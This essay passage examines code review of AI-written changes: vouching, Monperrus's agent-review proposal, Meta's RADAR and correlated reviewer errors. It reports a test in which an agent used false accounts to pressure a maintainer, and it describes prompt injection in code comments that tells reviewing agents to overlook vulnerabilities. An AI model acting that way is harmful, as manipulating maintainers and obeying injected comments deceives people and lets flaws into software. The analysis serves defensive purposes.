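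| Job of a license | Linux sign-off | Vouch | Debian membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens people before they practice | No | Yes, by one maintainer's judgment | Yes, including identity and skills |
| Gives the holder a personal duty | To the project, on the public record | Only what the project's rules add | To the project |
| Allows an authority to revoke it | No, though maintainers may ignore a sender | Yes, in any project that uses the list | Yes |
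| Lets strangers rely on it | Hardly | Other projects can | Partly |

Vouch is strongest on revocation because a denunciation, unlike a dismissal by an employer, can apply to an account in every project that shares the list. This also makes mistakes more serious. A licensing board has to give reasons and usually allows an appeal, whereas a maintainer may block someone after a bad-tempered argument, and other projects may copy the decision without knowing why.

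Vouch's greater weakness is that it lists accounts, and a person who loses one can open another. An agent could run several. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used false accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Such accounts could also recommend one another or make a newcomer seem more popular than they are.

People have done this without agents. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz Utils, a set of compression tools, while messages from other accounts pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 added a hidden way to break into computers that used the software. Vouch would very likely have admitted Jia Tan, because the early work was good. Debian's identity checks make it harder to create many false identities, but they wouldn't stop a real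 person with patience and bad intentions.

### The cost to newcomers

Vouching could shut out people who have talent but no contacts. A student in a country with few open-source developers may write a careful introduction and never get a reply. The immediate loss of code might be small. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research which found that casual contributors made up 49 percent of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2 percent of the commits. The long-term loss could be much larger, because projects need newcomers to replace their current maintainers.

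One-time contributors already seem to be doing worse. In a study cited in the survey, Afroz and colleagues estimated that these contributors' merge rate was 18 percent lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. Maintainers may have become stricter, or the submissions may have become worse. Either way, a capable newcomer's work is now more likely to arrive among many poor submissions and receive less attention.

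Supporters can reply that a project without a gate also shuts newcomers out if reviewers are too busy to read their work. A short introduction is also a much smaller demand than years of contributions, and most reviewers say they want to keep a way for newcomers to contribute. Asked about suspected AI-assisted pull requests from passing newcomers, 56 percent of survey respondents said they would ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding before review, and 38 percent said they would ask for a discussion first.

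Reviewers also gave little weight to reputation when they judged AI-written changes from newcomers. Only 23 percent said an active GitHub profile strongly influenced whether they found the newcomer credible. The figures were 82 percent for a professional response to initial feedback and 81 percent for good evidence of testing, both of which a newcomer can provide within a week.

This is a good reply if someone reads the introductions, but the signals are becoming less useful. The researchers think it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change. That was probably true when people wrote their own replies, but an agent can now run the tests, answer politely and write an introduction that sounds personal. A maintainer could talk to the newcomer by video, but that would take up time the gate was supposed to save, and it would put off people who are shy or prefer to stay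 anonymous.

LLVM also protects newcomers by telling contributors not to use AI on the easy tasks it labels "good first issues", which it reserves for people to learn from. An agent could finish these tasks sooner, but the project would then need another way to train future reviewers. LLVM can't easily detect violations, so this rule also relies on contributors' honesty.

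## Letting agents review and approve the work of agents

Companies and volunteer projects are both short of people to read changes, and many now have agents do some of the reading. The ordinary-contributor argument puts agents only in the author's seat and leaves review to people. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that agents should take over most of the reviewing too:

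1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review, at lower cost and in greater volume than people.
2. When agents write the code, human review gives little assurance and can't keep up.
3. A rule that a person must review every change therefore costs more than it gains.

Under this proposal, one agent reviews another's code, and a person steps in only if the reviewing agent is uncertain or the change is high-risk. Monperrus also keeps human review for new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received. The last exception covers more than it seems to, including the online store's sales tax change if the tax authority's letter never reached the agents. But neither agent could detect that the letter was missing, so neither would have a reason to call a person.

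### Can agents do everything a reviewer does?

Monperrus's paper reports no new experiment. It goes through the purposes of code review that Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge and keeping colleagues aware of changes.

The case for agent review is strongest for coding conventions. An agent can see an unclear name in the code and both point it out and fix it, and many of human reviewers' comments were already about problems of this kind.

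The main evidence on defects is that agents solve more than 80 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench. That measures how well they write fixes, which is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Monperrus also cites studies in which AI models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained people, but a reviewer can write good comments and still overlook most of the defects in a change.

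Some critics say that only people can judge whether a change fits the system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that this judgment belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews. That works for large decisions, but an ordinary pull request might add a second function for rounding money, and no design document will mention a detail that small. A better reply would be that an agent can search the whole repository for an existing function, which few human reviewers have time to do.

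An agent can also explain any change on request, but people learn from the explanation only if they read it. Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. Both would take some of the time saved on review.

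Whether an agent or a person is cheaper depends on the size of the change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average price of $15 to $25 for a thorough agent review. If an engineer's time is worth $100 an hour, the ten minutes a person needs to review Google's median change cost about $17. A person's review of a 1,000-line change would cost nearly $700. Agents are therefore clearly cheaper for large changes but little or no cheaper for small ones, though they still save the author from waiting for a colleague. Anthropic now also sells quicker reviews.

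### How many defects AI reviewers find

Fagan judged an inspection by the share of existing errors it found, but vendors of review agents more often count comments. After Anthropic began using agents to review its own code, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. The agents evidently comment on many changes that people would have left without substantive comments, but this figure doesn't show how many comments were right or how many defects remained.

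A different model can review the same change to look for the remaining defects. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blog post by a working developer, reports five weeks of logs in which models from OpenAI, xAI or Google reviewed changes after Claude had. Of the 51 such reviews, 45 found at least one bug that held up on checking, and 29 found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

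These numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious findings, and all the serious bugs came from about ten changes. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, and some code changed between the two reviews. Claude also decided which findings were real. Most importantly, paddo did not compare these results with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The logs show that one agent's approval can leave serious defects behind, but not how often this happens.

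A company can measure its own reviewer more directly. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case for its AI reviewer and adopts a new prompt, tool or model only if the reviewer's score rises. This is close to Fagan's measure for faults that somebody noticed, but an unnoticed fault, such as a tax bill that was a cent too low, would never become a test case.

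### Do people who review agents' code add anything?

Monperrus gives two reasons for doubting human review of agents' code. One is that agents write long, plausible code whose errors are hard to see in a diff, so people approve it because it looks right and passes its tests. The other is that the number of changes grows faster than the number of reviewers.

Monperrus supports the claim about approval without scrutiny by citing Czerwonka and colleagues, a 2015 paper that predates coding agents. Newer evidence is mixed. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied approved about half of all pull requests without comment, while reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied left more comments per change than before.

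A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, also had mixed results. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that it had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, and that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Eighty-two percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Eleven percent said reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which is the rubber stamp Monperrus describes. But 58 percent said they understand the code's intent but not every detail. Such a reviewer may miss a faulty line and still notice that the store is taxing each item separately.

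In public projects, people seem to have begun checking agents' work more often. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the level for people's pull requests. They warn that such trends depend on how researchers count. For 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

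The argument from volume is stronger, as the store's queue showed. But it supports choosing which changes people read, and it doesn't show that their reading is useless. Monperrus's proposal depends on human review being effective, since it sends people the riskiest changes. If people can't find errors in agents' code, they won't find them in those changes either. Monperrus could answer that people with fewer changes to review would read more carefully. That is plausible, but it implies that human review can give real assurance when reviewers have time.

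### Teams that no longer require a human reader

*Harness engineering*, a February 2026 post from OpenAI, describes an unusually complete version of agent review. Over five months, a team that began with three engineers built an internal product with about a million lines of code, none of it written by hand. Agents reviewed their own changes, asked other agents for reviews, and revised until those agents approved the changes. People could review the roughly 1,500 pull requests but did not have to. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. They then wrote down their principles for good code and had agents regularly find and fix violations.

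StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, adopted a stricter rule for what it calls its software factory. Humans may neither write nor review the code. The company relies on scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do, and it stores them where the coding agents can't see them. The agents' software runs against imitations of services such as Slack, and an AI model judges how often the results would satisfy the user. This applies the hidden-test method to a whole product, but if a scenario misstated the tax rule, software that calculated the wrong tax would still pass.

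Both teams started with new code. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, points out that most teams don't, and compares those teams to roads that driverless cars share with human drivers. Cate's more modest experiment aimed to build an automated gate that a pull request must pass before its author may ask for a person's attention.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the review process for an established product. Claude first runs the tests while a second agent reads the change. After the author opens a pull request, several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, including billing.

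The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author. If that person is the author, nobody except the engineer who wanted the change has to see it, which GitHub's approval rule for Copilot prevents.

Wang reports that the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 percent. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the team would have reverted 20 percent more changes in total. This is a good result for such rapid growth, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the review system, because newer models may also have written better code.

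Agents can also prolong a review needlessly. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the reviewing agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Anthropic had told its customers that approval was "still a human call." That changed on November 23, when its *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced a test version of a product with three agents. Code Review looks for bugs. PR Steward works on those bugs, on failing tests and on conflicts with other changes, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals can approve a change if the customer's team has written a policy that allows it. Anthropic warns that the product may miss bugs and security flaws.

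*Claude Ship*, Anthropic's web page for the product, advises customers to start in a mode where Claude Approvals posts its decisions but approves nothing, and to enforce those decisions once they match their reviewers'. This is a sensible way to start, though agreement means little if the reviewers were approving changes without reading them. Teams can require a person to approve sensitive code and choose whether the author counts as an approver. They should also require a second person to approve edits to the policy file, for the same reason as with Copilot's instruction files.

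In LeadDev's survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. Since 82 percent said people still review most or all AI-generated code, much of this agent review must be in addition to human review. Kerner also reports that 74 percent always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not defects the tool misses.

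StrongDM's rule conflicts directly with advice from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used guidance on software security. In notes to its 2025 list of the main risks to web applications, OWASP says developers should be able to read and fully understand all the code they submit, even if an AI wrote it. They should also review such code thoroughly for vulnerabilities, ideally with their own eyes as well as security tools. Companies don't have to follow this advice, but some of the compliance rules covered earlier go further and require a person.

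### How Meta decides which changes need a person

Risk-tiered review falls between the positions of StrongDM and OWASP. It sends risky changes to people and lets automated checks approve the rest. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest documented example, RADAR. Meta built it after the number of changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year and people reviewed a smaller share of them within 24 hours.

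RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under Sarbanes-Oxley controls, and anything for which Meta requires additional review. The remaining rules depend on who or what wrote the change.

| Source of the change | Does an AI model review each change? | Risk score needed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes the same fixed edit everywhere | No | None | Staff have vetted the program |
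| An AI tool for bulk edits | Yes | Usually the safest 20% | Staff have vetted its setup |
| An AI agent following a runbook | Yes | Safest 50% for trusted runbooks, otherwise 20% | A clean record and a daily limit |
| A person | Yes | Safest 5% by default | A suitable role and responsibility for running the software |

A runbook is a standing set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents (failures in live systems) in the past 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted its changes.

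The risk score is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta ranks changes by this score, so a threshold at the 50th percentile admits the half rated least risky. One organization within Meta has relaxed the threshold for automated changes so much that it effectively skips this step and relies on the model review that follows.

In the model review, an AI model reads the change and approves it only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as added tests or the removal of unused code, and the model rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. If the model finds a suspected logic error, a security flaw or a substantial change of structure, the change goes to a person. RADAR also requires deterministic checks, such as automated tests, to give acceptable results. It merges approved changes from automated sources after a set waiting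 period, during which a person can still reject them.

Changes written by humans have two levels of approval. A change that passes the first can merge immediately and get human review afterward. A change that also meets stricter criteria needs no human review.

RADAR's decision depends on the author of a change as well as the change itself. If two runbooks produce identical changes but one runbook has a history of reverts, RADAR will send that runbook's change to a person and merge the other. In effect, Meta gives each runbook a permit based on its record and withdraws the permit after an incident. CodeRabbit treats its human engineers similarly. Its chief executive told Kerner that most low-risk changes there need no human review, but that an engineer who ships risky changes without requesting review loses this freedom until their record improves.

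A risk score can also miss errors that nobody notices, because Meta's model predicts incidents and these errors never become incidents. The store's tax change is one line long and would cause no outage, so such a model might well rate it as safe. A store would have to exclude tax code explicitly, as Meta excludes code under Sarbanes-Oxley controls.

### A third of the reverts and a fiftieth of the incidents

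RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the study. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. These differences are far too large to be chance. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, and these would have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them.

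The risk score alone could account for much of the gap. As an example of how it works, Adams and colleagues describe flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes and catching 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 90 percent of changes would then include the remaining 40 percent of incident-causing ones:

incident rate of unflagged changes / incident rate of flagged changes = (40 / 90) / (60 / 10) ≈ 1/13

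Even without review, the unflagged changes would cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones. A stricter threshold, the eligibility rules and the model review's tendency to approve simple changes would widen the gap further. RADAR's result is therefore good evidence that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but much weaker evidence that agents review them as well as people would.

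A fair test would send human reviewers a random half of the changes that RADAR is ready to approve. Meta did not do this, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of random assignment limits their conclusions. They give more direct evidence in a footnote. Experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This supports Meta's decision, though the experts were judging their own company's system after the fact.

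During the rollout, Meta moved the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31 percent. Adams and colleagues conclude that the move let RADAR approve more changes without making the software less safe, but they give no earlier approval rate. They also report the same one third and one fiftieth for all 535,290 changes, so readers can't compare safety before and after the move.

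An overall average could hide a problem with the newly admitted changes. Suppose the safest quarter of changes causes one incident per 100,000 changes and the next quarter causes five. The average is three, which may look acceptable, but a manager deciding whether to admit the second quarter should look at its own rate of five.

Adams and colleagues state that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%," which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. Their table of results repeats the figure without giving the two medians. If they meant that human-reviewed changes took 330 percent longer, RADAR cut the time by about 77 percent. If they meant 3.3 times as long, the cut was about 70 percent. The reported 35 percent drop in the time spent waiting for and undergoing review doesn't have this problem. But both comparisons favor RADAR because simple changes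 tend to close sooner anyway.

### When two reviewers miss the same defect

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer can silently approve a faulty change, and that an agent from the same model family as the author may overlook the kinds of error that family tends to make. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents, possibly using different models, to approve a change before it merges. Additional reviewers, human or AI, help less the more they miss the same errors, and a correlation can measure this overlap.

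If each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of defects, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

share of defects both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the share that both would miss if their mistakes were unrelated. The second is the covariance, which measures how far their misses coincide. With *m* at 20 percent, the formula gives:

| Correlation between misses | Defects that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
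|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many defects get through as two unrelated reviewers would miss.

More copies of the same agent may catch few additional defects. Suppose 11 percent of defects fall in a blind spot where every copy fails, and each copy independently misses one in ten of the rest. One copy then misses about 20 percent of all defects, two miss 12 percent, and five still miss 11 percent. In the Claude Code team's process, agents vote on whether a reported bug is real, which doesn't help catch bugs that no agent reported.

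In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson, who later chaired the ACM task force on licensing, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile defense program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Individual versions rarely failed, but in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, far more than independence would predict. In two cases, eight versions failed. Different students made mistakes on the same inputs, even though they had not copied from one another, because some inputs were hard to handle correctly.

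AI models have even more in common than those students, including much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

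These studies are evidence against assuming that a second company's model provides an independent opinion, but they mostly used test questions and did not examine code review, so they don't supply a value of *r* for two reviewing agents. A different model can still help. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one task in all four runs, and a Google model passed them every time. On another task, models from every company failed.

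The formula also shows how much a mediocre human reviewer can contribute. Suppose an agent misses 20 percent of defects, and the company adds a person who misses 60 percent but whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Together they miss 20 percent of 60 percent, or 12 percent. The company would get the same result by adding a second agent that is much more accurate than the person but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first agent's. A person who approves everything without reading it adds nothing. People and agents may also share mistakes, for example if both rely on the manager's vague instruction about tax.

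Requiring two agents to agree also holds up more good changes. If each agent wrongly objects to 10 percent of good changes and their errors are independent, together they hold up 19 percent. Someone then has to separate these from the changes that have real problems.

Sending people only the changes that agents are uncertain about doesn't help much either. Monperrus wants developers to train reviewing agents to report when they are uncertain, which would be useful when an agent has some sign of trouble. In the tax example, the instruction, the code and the tests all appear to agree, so both agents could report high confidence in the wrong answer even with this training.

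### Reviewers that attackers can rehearse against

Shared mistakes are more dangerous when someone causes them on purpose. An attacker can hide instructions in the code, for example in a comment, telling the reviewing agent to overlook a vulnerability. Researchers call this prompt injection. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved it and that human reviewers don't face the same attack.

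An attacker with access to the model can privately test wordings until one works. That wording will probably work on other copies of the same model, so for this change the correlation between five reviewers could be close to 1. The attacker can't practice on a particular human reviewer in the same way.

The reviewer's approval also leaves it unclear who must answer for the result. LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48 percent chose the person who requested the change and 14 percent the person who approved it. The person who requested the change may have read none of the code. In reply to a related objection, Monperrus argues that ethical questions belong in the planning of software and in monitoring after release. Those may be the right stages to ask whether a feature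 violates users' privacy, but that wouldn't help the requester notice a line inserted by an attacker in a change that only agents have read.

RADAR avoids part of this danger because it excludes open-source code and considers human-written changes only if they come from Meta's own staff. A company that copies the risk tiers but also accepts changes from outsiders would do well to have a person review all of the outsiders' changes, even those with low risk scores.
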